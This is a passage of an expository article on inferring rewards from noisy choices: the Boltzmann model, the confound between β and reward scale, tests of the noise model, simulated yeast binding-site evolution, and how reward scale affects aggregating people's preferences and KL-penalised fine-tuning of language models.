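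Time series are unlikely to supply the missing scale for yeast binding sites. The standard error of s after T generations is about 2/√(NT) when the variant's frequency is near 50%. If losing a REB1 site lowers fitness by 0.9 parts in a million and N is ten million, a biologist would have to follow one variant for about two million generations before the estimate of s was twice its standard error.

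### Watching an agent learn

An agent's choice frequencies may change because it is still discovering what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees the reward of each action it takes, and an observer that sees only the actions.

They first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is the one the learner took last, but cannot in general learn more. A learner that always takes the first action might get a reward of 1 for it and 0 for the others, or the same reward for all of them, and more observations would not show which.

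The second learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study follows the Boltzmann model with fixed β, using reward estimates that converge to the truth. As in a single choice, the observer can then recover the differences between all the rewards by dividing log-odds by β, using the frequency of each action so far in place of its probability. Early mistakes distort these frequencies, but the distortion fades. Suppose β = 1 and A is better than B by 1, but the learner makes its first 100 choices at random before discovering this. The estimated difference is about 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000. They prove a general bound on the error, which is weaker when the learner rarely takes some of the actions.

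An observer who watches the learning process still needs to know β. If the learner's estimates scale with the true rewards, reward scale and β are confounded at every stage of learning.

Even the shape of the learning curve is ambiguous. If the log-odds of choosing the better option rise from 1 to 2, the learner may have discovered a larger reward difference or become more consistent. Under the drift-diffusion model, response times can distinguish these explanations. A learner with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5 has a mean decision time of 0.92 seconds. If the drift doubles, the mean time falls to 0.76 seconds. If the threshold doubles instead, the mean time rises to 3.05 seconds.

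## Checking the model of noise

Response times, time series, calibration and comparisons between agents help only if the model that links them to reward or fitness is right. So far, the observer has assumed that the agent's mistakes follow a known pattern and has only had to estimate how often they occur. Without this assumption, behaviour leaves much more than the scale of the reward undetermined.

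### Splitting behaviour into reward and planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent as a reward plus a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The Boltzmann model with a given β is one such planner. An observer who knows only the policy has to find a planner and a reward that together produce it, and the paper proves that any reward can produce the policy when paired with a suitable planner. The proof simply chooses the planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is.

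For an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, three pairs are especially easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward | The agent appears to |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for every action | Want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for the others | Want to do exactly what it does |
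| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for the others | Do whatever it most dislikes |

The second row is the noiseless counterpart of the log-policy reward. A more worrying alternative is the true pair with both signs reversed, in which the agent wants the opposite of what it really wants and plans to get as little of that as possible. If a Boltzmann agent picks A over B 73% of the time, A's reward may be higher by 1 with β = 1, or B's may be higher by 1 with β = −1. Watching the agent in more environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping but not this one, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

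The true explanation is at most slightly simpler than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a short program can produce the policy by applying the pair's planner to its reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The reversed pair is about as complex as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs.

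A simplicity prior might still separate two pairs of similar length, because it typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the minus signs add ten bits, the true pair would be about a thousand times as probable as the reversed one. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and a planner that minimises a function can be just as short as one that maximises it.

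Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The policy already records what each person would pay, but the true pair must also record how much of that amount was a mistake. People disagree about this and sometimes change their minds.

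### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is a powerful assumption of this kind, because it rules out the reversed pair and leaves only compatible rewards that differ by shaping, redistribution and a positive factor.

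Evidence for such an assumption must come from something other than the behaviour it explains. An experimenter can set the reward and check whether people choose as the model predicts, but this works only if they actually pursue that reward. An observer can also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but an observer who could read Alice's "program" would see whether she was working out probabilities from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to know what the symbols in her brain mean.

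An observer who keeps the general form of the Boltzmann model can still assume too little. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies pairwise comparisons in which the log-odds are

$$\log \frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Here β_ij reflects how much attention the person gives to the comparison between i and j, and η_ij is a default, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. If both can differ from pair to pair, any rewards fit any set of choice probabilities, because the observer can pick the rewards and the attention freely and then set each default to match the probability for that pair. For the agent that picks A 73% of the time, B's reward could be 10 higher than A's, with β_ij = 0.1 and a default of 2 in favour of A. Even without defaults, any rewards fit as long as they agree with the majority choice for each pair.

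A nearly even split may therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. An ordinary Boltzmann model fitted to such data can even get the ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, because they notice C's flaws next to B but usually miss them next to A. The majority is right about every pair. But if every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted model ranks the options by the sum of their win rates, which is 128% for B and 120% for A, so it puts B first.

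### Which errors the inference tolerates

No assumed planner will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate work this out for unlimited data under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies as the true reward does.

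| Assumed planner | Enough for the right optimal policies | Enough for the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The assumption is exactly right | Nothing, except in trivial environments |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The assumption is right except for the value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy (MCE) | No simple condition | The assumption is right except for the temperature |

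For example, suppose an agent values three options at 2, 1 and 0 but picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will infer that the first option is best, but will wrongly infer that the other two are equally good. The observer can also get the best option wrong if the agent usually takes a worse one. For instance, a person who wants to stop smoking but smokes on most days will appear to want to smoke. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can make the same mistake about an MCE agent, because the agent may pass up an immediate reward to reach a state with many worthless actions.

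The stronger standard counts even a swap of two policies with almost equal value as a failure, so failing it does not imply a large error. But even the tolerant entries in the table require the observer to know the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and they guarantee nothing about other environments.

### How a wrong model appears as a temperature

An observer who fits a Boltzmann model will always get some value of β, even if the model is wrong. Suppose half of a group have log-odds of 3 for A over B, and the other half choose at random, with log-odds of 0. The first half pick A 95.3% of the time and the second half 50%. Together they pick A 72.6% of the time, which gives pooled log-odds of about 0.98. This is lower than the average of 1.5 because the probability rises more slowly as it nears 100%. Raising the log-odds from 1.5 to 3 adds only 13.5 percentage points to the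 probability of picking A, while lowering them from 1.5 to 0 removes 31.8.

The error depends on the difference in reward between A and B. If that difference is 1, the first half of the people have β = 3 and the second half have β = 0. The next table changes the difference and keeps the people the same.

| Difference in reward | Log-odds, first half | Log-odds, second half | Pooled log-odds | Apparent β |
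|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

The apparent β is close to the average of 1.5 only when the difference is small. For large differences, the pooled log-odds cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10, because the random half choose the worse option half the time, so at least a quarter of all choices are for the worse option.

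Disagreement between people also looks like noise. If the second half had log-odds of −3, the group would split evenly and β would appear to be zero, although each person chooses consistently. The same arithmetic applies to one person who is attentive in the morning and tired in the afternoon.

### Checks on choices

An observer can test the Boltzmann model using predictions that do not depend on the rewards or on β. One is that the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, the mixed group's log-odds are 0.98 for A over B and 0.98 for B over C. The model therefore predicts log-odds of 1.95 for A over C, which means choosing A 88% of the time, but the group chooses A only 75% of the time.

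Xing proves that pairwise comparisons fit a Boltzmann model exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Xing applies this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of rewards can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the probability that it would produce 4.2% or more is below 1%.

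So the Boltzmann model is wrong for these votes, but only slightly. Using it loses an estimated 0.0013 bits or so per comparison, after allowing for sampling noise. The test doesn't show that limited attention is the cause of the misfit, because the votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling can produce the same pattern, as the mixed group shows.

Passing the test would not prove much either. If people have a fixed liking for familiar formats, each answer's format adds a constant to its log-odds against any other answer. The log-odds still add up, and the observer will count the liking as part of the reward even if people would reject it on reflection.

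When people choose among more than two options, the observer can test independence from irrelevant alternatives, the property that Luce's axiom requires. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The Boltzmann model predicts that the commuter will use each of the three a third of the time. More likely, they will still drive half the time and split the rest evenly between the buses, which would raise the log-odds of car over red bus from 0 to 0.69. About 100 choices before the change and 100 after it would be enough to detect this difference at two standard errors.

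A third check is to estimate β separately on several tasks with known rewards. A β that falls as the stakes rise, as in the table, suggests a mixture of people or some other error in the model. A stable β is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the people Ghosal and colleagues simulated had a stable β when they undervalued the future.

The observer can also fit the model to some of the data and predict the rest. The held-out data should come from new sets of options or new environments, because a planning model with an unrestricted reward can fit almost any policy in a single environment. It also helps to compare the model's predictions with random guesses and with the predictions of a flexible model that assumes nothing about reward.

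Finally, the errors should have no pattern once the observer has allowed for the options. A simple check is to ask each person the same question twice. If everyone in the mixed group really picked A 72.6% of the time, they would give the same answer twice in 60% of cases. The actual figure would be 70%, because the consistent half rarely change their answers. The observer could then analyse the groups separately or, without labels, fit a mixture as Zhu and colleagues did with the storks. The check assumes that people decide afresh the second time rather than remembering their first answer.

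### Consistent mistakes

People often repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by the same slightly longer route four days in a row. Even if the observer knows that the person only wants a short walk, the standard Boltzmann model predicts that they will probably take the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. If there were only two routes and β couldn't be negative, the best-fitting β would be zero, which means the model would describe a perfectly predictable person as choosing at random.

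Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. In effect, the person draws a policy once and keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but every action the person takes is evidence about which policy they have. After four days on the longer route, the model expects a fifth. The scale confound remains, because β and J again appear only as a product.

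They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The reward was known, and each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. In all three kitchen layouts, the standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it had data from only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

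This is strong evidence that the errors in this game are systematic. Laidlaw and Dragan also say that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour. That does not always follow, because Skalse and Abate proved that a poor model can still identify the best policy if people take the best action most often. But the players violated that condition by repeatedly taking the same suboptimal action in some situations. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their own model to infer rewards better, but they did not test this.

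### Letting β vary

If people are more reliable on some questions than on others, the observer can let β vary. But Xing's result shows that β can explain anything if it varies freely enough, so the observer also needs information from outside the choices.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. As the estimate rises, β for that comparison falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The experiments used questions designed to trigger such biases and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the varying β, and about 2% after training with a fixed or random β.

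On a single question with three biased labels and one unbiased label, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if β for the biased labels is less than a third of β for the unbiased one. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, unbiased answers were over 80 percentage points more common than with a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The annotators were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on real people's biases.

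The varying β in this method is better thought of as a weight that controls how much each comparison counts. It is not really a rationality parameter, because it depends on which answer the person chose. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 2, and β is 0.9 when a person chooses it and 0.1 when they choose the other. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 86% and 45%, which add up to 131%.

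*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lets β vary between features of the reward. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop beside it. Each feature's effect on behaviour is the product of its weight and its own β. If both features have a weight of 2, but β is 1 for the cup and 0.1 for the laptop, the laptop appears to matter a tenth as much. An observer could still recover the ratio of the two weights if both features shared one β, but separate β's make this impossible, so the observer can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or forgot about it.

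The proposed remedy is for the robot to look for relevant features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tell the person which ones it is unsure about and request new demonstrations. Features that a person attends to tend to vary little, so high variation suggests neglect. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests led to better estimates of the reward than random requests or just collecting more demonstrations. The method relies on the request raising β for the neglected feature without changing the reward. If the request makes people care more about the laptop, the estimate will be too high.

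### Simulated evolution with known fitness

Geneticists can check their model of noise more directly, because they can simulate a population whose fitness function they know. Haldane and colleagues did this for binding sites. They simulated many populations of 1,000 organisms, each with one ten-letter site and a Fermi–Dirac fitness curve, and tried to recover the curve's parameters from the sequences that evolved. When mutation was rare and the populations had reached a steady state, the estimates converged to the true values. They then violated each condition in turn.

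| Violation | b | μ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much mutation | Too low | Too low | No clear bias, but less precise |
| Too little time | Too high | Too low | Too low |

With too much mutation, many sequences are new mutants that selection has not yet removed. Weak sites are therefore too common, so the fit overestimates their fitness. The resulting low b looks like a high temperature, although neither the physics of binding nor the fitness curve has changed.

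This matters for yeast because the fitted b was below its physical value for ten of the 12 factors. Haldane and colleagues cite a mutation rate of 0.22 per billion letters per cell division. At that rate, new mutations arrive too quickly at a ten-letter site if the effective population size is above about 27 million. The estimated size is about ten million, so a new mutation appears at a site about every 45 generations. Most disappear within about 16 generations, so yeast only roughly meets the condition that mutation is rare. However, only about 0.1% of letters vary within a yeast population, so about 1% of ten-letter sites should exist in more than one version. The bias from too much mutation is therefore probably small.

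Reaching a steady state takes about as many generations as pass between mutations at a single letter, which is five billion for yeast. At eight generations a day, that is about two million years. The most recent split between yeast species was 5 to 10 million years ago, so there has probably been enough time, provided that selection has not changed much since.

### Selection at individual sites

The yeast fits also pool all the sites for one factor, just as the mixed group pools people. If sites near essential genes face stronger selection than others, no single fitness curve applies to them all. To check for this, Haldane and colleagues took 25 factors and compared the binding energies of sites that regulate essential genes with those of sites that regulate other genes. They found a significant difference only for RPN4, and 25 tests at the 5% level would produce about one such result by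 chance.

They also checked whether binding energy was related to other properties of the site or its gene. It was significantly related to growth after deletion of the gene for one factor (MSN2), to the gene's level of activity for another (DAL80), and to the site's distance from the start of the gene for a third (RPN4). It correlated weakly with the rate at which the gene's protein evolves for four factors, again including RPN4. For every factor except PDR3, sites near essential genes were no more similar between two yeast species than other sites were.

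The tests thus show no consistent sign of site-specific selection. But RPN4 turns up in three of them, which is another reason to doubt the fitted estimate that losing an RPN4 site is nearly lethal. Many other factors had few sites, so the tests could easily have missed real differences.

If sites differ, the fit still returns a single set of parameters, which describe a kind of average. Suppose half of a factor's sites have S = 20 and half have S = 5. Suppose also that each site is either strong or weak, and that mutation alone would make one in a thousand strong. Then almost all of the first half are strong, but only 13% of the second half. Fitting the pooled data gives an S of 7.2, well below the average of 12.5. Averaging can also lower b. If every site had a sharp threshold but the thresholds were spread over several kcal/mol, the combined curve would fall gradually.

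Haldane and colleagues also suggest that averaging may explain why the fitted loss of fitness is mild when yeast loses a REB1 or MCM1 site, even though yeast needs both factors to live. A few essential sites could be hidden among many less important ones. They also point out that their tests cannot exclude selection that varies both between sites and over time. In that case, each site might be closely tuned to its own changing optimum, and the variation that the model attributes to drift would not be noise.

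## Deciding whether the missing scale matters

Even if the Boltzmann model passes every check, the observer cannot infer the scale of the reward from choices alone. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. A robot that serves one person may never need the scale, but a council that wants to add up its residents' preferences needs it.

### A test for harmless ambiguity

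Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let f(r) be everything that unlimited data of some kind would show if the reward were r, such as the agent's policy. Let g(r) be the answer the observer wants, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards r₁ and r₂,

$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2)$$

If every reward that fits the data gives the same answer, the observer can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues treat β as known. If it is unknown, the pair (r, β) replaces r, and the observer can test whether the scale matters by checking whether (r, β) and (cr, β/c) give the same answer.

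If two kinds of data have different ambiguities, and neither is simply more informative than the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. Combining demonstrations with noisy comparisons does not help with the scale, however, because neither can separate the reward's scale from β when β is unknown.

| Use of the inferred reward | Does the scale matter? |
|---|---|
| Finding the best policy or ranking policies | No |
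| Predicting the agent at its present temperature | No |
| Predicting the agent at half its present temperature | No |
| Predicting the agent at a stated β, such as 2 | Yes |
| Adding a separately specified cost | Yes |
| Adding rewards across people | Yes, unless all the scales are wrong by the same factor |
| Fine-tuning a language model with a fixed penalty | Yes |
| Fine-tuning it with a fixed limit on change | No |

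### Uses that involve one agent

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected total reward by c, so the best policy stays the best in every environment. Other ambiguities can change which policy is best when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if reward can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly in one environment can imply any expected reward for actions whose transition probabilities differ in another. For a robot that learns in one building and works in another, the missing scale is therefore a smaller problem than this ambiguity.

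Predicting the same agent at the same temperature is also safe, but predicting it at another temperature may not be. The agent that picks A 73% of the time would pick it 88% of the time at β = 2 if the reward difference is 1, and almost always if the difference is 10. The observer can still predict what would happen if the agent's current β doubled, because the log-odds would rise from 1 to 2 in both cases.

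The missing scale matters when the designer adds a penalty that was not inferred from the same behaviour. Suppose a robot's owner chooses daily cleaning over weekly cleaning 73% of the time, and the designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of daily cleaning to account for extra wear on the machine. With β = 1, daily cleaning is worth 1 more than weekly cleaning before the penalty, so the robot should clean every day. With β = 4, it is worth only 0.25 more, so the robot should clean once a week. The designer can avoid the problem by also observing how the owner trades cleaning against money. If each extra pound that daily cleaning costs lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 0.2, then daily cleaning is worth £5 more to the owner than weekly cleaning, whatever β is, and the designer can compare this with the cost of wear in pounds.

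Engineers face the same difficulty when they learn one reward from demonstrations and another from comparisons, then combine them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that this requires reconciling the two scales. They instead infer one reward from all the feedback, using a separate probability model for each kind. The models for demonstrations and comparisons each contain a β. As with two agents that share a reward, the data can in principle determine only the ratio of the two β's.

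### Adding rewards across people

Ann picks A over B 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), and Ben picks B over A 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). If only one option can go ahead and the aim is to maximise total reward, the right choice depends on their β's.

| Ann's β | Ben's β | Ann's gain from A | Ben's loss from A | Better in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | A, by 10 |
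| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | B, by 2 |

All three rows predict the same choices. A is better whenever Ben's β is more than half of Ann's, so the observer needs only the ratio of their scales. If the observer instead normalises each person's rewards so that their best and worst options are 1 apart, Ann's and Ben's preferences cancel out and the options tie. That may be a fair rule, but the observer has then chosen to give everyone equal weight without learning how much each person cares.

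The usual way of training language models on human feedback makes such a decision implicitly. It fits a single reward to comparisons from many annotators, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. If Ann and Ben contribute the same number of comparisons, A wins 58% of them, and the fitted reward favours A by 0.3. When preferences are weak, this procedure roughly takes the average, across people, of β times reward, so consistent people count for more than careless ones who care just as much.

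Even a shared β does not solve the problem if each person contributes little data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone has the same β and values every option between 0 and 1. They ask how far a method's chosen option can fall short of the option with the highest average value. The difficulty comes from minorities with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, 20% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the other 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Votes between any two options then split almost evenly, although A's average value is 0.20 and every other option's is 0.08. If the shares were adjusted to make the split exact, no method could identify A from one comparison per person.

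In general, if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee to come closer to the best average than a factor of

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.02 for β = 0.5, 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20. Noisier people are easier to serve because we can learn more from their votes about how strongly they prefer an option. At a low β, someone who cares ten times as much has a vote probability nearly ten times further from 50%, whereas at a high β both people vote for their preferred option almost every time.

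Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves this factor. This method looks for a policy that no rival beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Fitting a single reward does worse, with a worst-case factor that grows at least in proportion to β, and exponentially in β when the model must also stay close to a reference model. These factors measure only the loss from pooling. If the β's also differ between people, the observer faces the question of Ann and Ben as well.

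### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Staying close to a reference model is standard practice in fine-tuning. Developers start with a trained language model, the reference, and adjust it to earn more of the learned reward. A penalty discourages large changes. For each prompt, the new policy π maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \rho \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where y ranges over possible answers. The second sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the new policy and the reference, and ρ is the weight of the penalty. (Many papers call it β, though it acts like a temperature.) As in the maximum-entropy derivation of the Boltzmann model, the solution is an exponential:

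$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\rho}$$

This has the same form as the evolutionary steady state, with the reference model in place of the neutral distribution, reward in place of log fitness, and 1/ρ in place of ν. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus if the reference model gives all answers equal probability. The result is then the ordinary Boltzmann model.

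Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the penalty ρ is 0.5. The fine-tuned model then gives the higher-reward answer e² times as often as the other, or about 7 to 1. If the learned reward is three times as large, the odds become e⁶, or about 400 to 1. Cutting the penalty to a third would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the penalty to the reward scale matters. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows this by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale.

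A developer could triple the scale of the learned reward by accident. With β set to 1, as is usual, annotators who pick the better answer 73% of the time produce a learned reward difference of 1, and annotators who pick it 95% of the time produce a difference of about 3. If the second group is just more careful, a developer who reuses a penalty that worked for the first group will get a fine-tuned model that moves much further from the reference, although nobody's preferences are stronger. Developers who choose a new penalty for each reward by looking at the results will correct for this without knowing the scale.

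The scale also affects how varied the model's answers are. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large the reward advantage must be, relative to the penalty, for the best strategy to dominate. An advantage of 9.2ρ over every alternative is enough to raise a strategy from 1% under the reference to 99%. That is 4.6 when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.009 when ρ is 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. It also points out that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference, whatever the penalty. Increasing the reward scale therefore does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

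Actual training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small penalty pushes it towards ever fewer valid answers, because concentrating on one correct answer is an easy way to be right. An inflated reward has the same effect as a small penalty, so it may reduce the variety of answers more than the formula predicts.

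Some training methods remove the scale by normalising the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant therefore has no effect. With two answers per group, the normalised rewards depend only on which answer has the higher reward.

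Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, interpret division by the standard deviation as a change in the penalty. The equivalent penalty on the original reward is ρ times the standard deviation, although their formula divides by it instead. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5 under the reference, so dividing by it once has the same effect as halving the penalty to 0.25, and the odds become 55 to 1. Tripled rewards would give 55 to 1 as well. (GRPO recalculates the standard deviation as the model changes, so its final odds differ from these.)

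GRPO gets this independence by normalising each prompt separately, so a prompt whose answers differ by 0.01 in reward gets the same weight as one whose answers differ by 3. The annotators' choices did reveal that the second difference is 300 times as large, but the normalisation discards that information.

Developers can keep such comparisons and still avoid needing the scale by limiting the KL divergence instead of penalising it. The policy with the highest expected reward within a fixed limit is the same for r and 3r. In the example, a limit of 0.33 leads to odds of about 7 to 1 at every scale. Gölz and colleagues prove that every penalised optimum is also the optimum for some limit, so the two approaches reach the same policies. They differ in whether the developer chooses an exchange rate between reward and divergence or a maximum divergence.

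### Whether reward has a true scale

There may be no true scale for choices to reveal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The utility function is "unique up to positive affine transformation", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. This means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that let it represent the same preferences.

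For example, suppose someone likes the seaside best, staying at home least and the mountains in between. Set the utility of the seaside to 1 and that of home to 0. If they are indifferent between the mountains for certain and a 70% chance of the seaside (otherwise home), the mountains have a utility of 0.7. Utilities of 13, 3 and 10 for the seaside, home and the mountains describe the same preferences, because 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 is also 10. Preferences between lotteries show that the mountains are 70% of the way from home to the seaside, but not how far apart home and the seaside are. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequential problems, where multiplying the reward by a positive factor doesn't change an agent's preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories.

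On this view, β has meaning only relative to a chosen unit of reward. If the holidaymaker is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 5 on the first scale, then β is 0.5 on the second. Neither value is more correct, because the log-odds of choosing the seaside over home are 5 on both scales. Log fitness is different because growth per generation gives it a unit.

*Expected utility* (2002) recounts that Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and that Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function. Maurice Allais, the best-known critic of expected utility theory, however, believed that people have a measurable strength of preference apart from their attitude to risk. A person might avoid a gamble because they dislike risk, even if the possible gain matters to them more than the possible loss. If he was right, utilities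 inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure strength of preference even within one person.

Comparing the strengths of one person's preferences would still not supply a unit of utility. For example, someone might say that going from home to the mountains is a bigger improvement than going from the mountains to the seaside, but that would remain true if every utility doubled.

The stronger argument for a real scale comes from comparisons between people. Most of us would say that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mild headache is for another. If each person's unit were purely conventional, this judgement would be neither true nor false, and there would be no fact about whether A or B is better for Ann and Ben together. A similar argument applies to one person over time. Someone who recovers from depression may say that everything matters more than before, although their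 preferences between lotteries are unchanged.

Both arguments support facts about ratios, such as how much Ann's concerns weigh against Ben's, or this year's against last year's, but neither requires an absolute unit. Ratios are enough for the uses in the table, because finding one person's best policy needs no scale and adding rewards across people needs only the ratios between their scales. The observer cannot infer these ratios from choices alone, and must either find other evidence, such as reports of wellbeing, or make a moral judgement about how to weigh people.

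### When to report a set of rewards

If all compatible rewards give the same answer, the observer can report one of them and state the unit. If the answers differ, reporting a set of rewards is more honest, because a single reward hides the difference. The set need not include every positive multiple. An observer who is confident that Ben's β is between 0.8 and 1.5 times Ann's can recommend A, because the whole range lies above the critical ratio of 0.5. If the range runs from 0.3 to 3, the observer should report that A is better when the ratio is above 0.5 and B is better when it is below.

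A set of rewards is also useful when the observer doesn't know who will use the reward or for what. Any member is enough to find the best policy, but a user who wants to add a penalty can see that the scale is missing. A probability distribution over rewards, such as the one Baur and colleagues compute, serves a similar purpose, although only the prior limits how widely it spreads over scale.

Kim and colleagues, who put an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, show how to work with a set of possible rewards in practice. Each limit rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. The set always contains a constant reward, which is useless because it makes every policy equally good. They therefore choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline known to be worse, such as a random policy. This works only because they have already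 fixed the scale by requiring the rewards to sum to 1. Otherwise, scaling up any reward that favours the demonstrators could make the separation arbitrarily large.

They tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew just one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so a perfect result would be zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. In a second experiment, language models learned to use arithmetic tools. There the team reported how often the learned model ranked the best answer above a nearly correct one, partly because this measure, unlike the shortfall, does not depend on the scale of the reward. Their method ranked the best answer higher 70% of the time on average,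 and the maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time.
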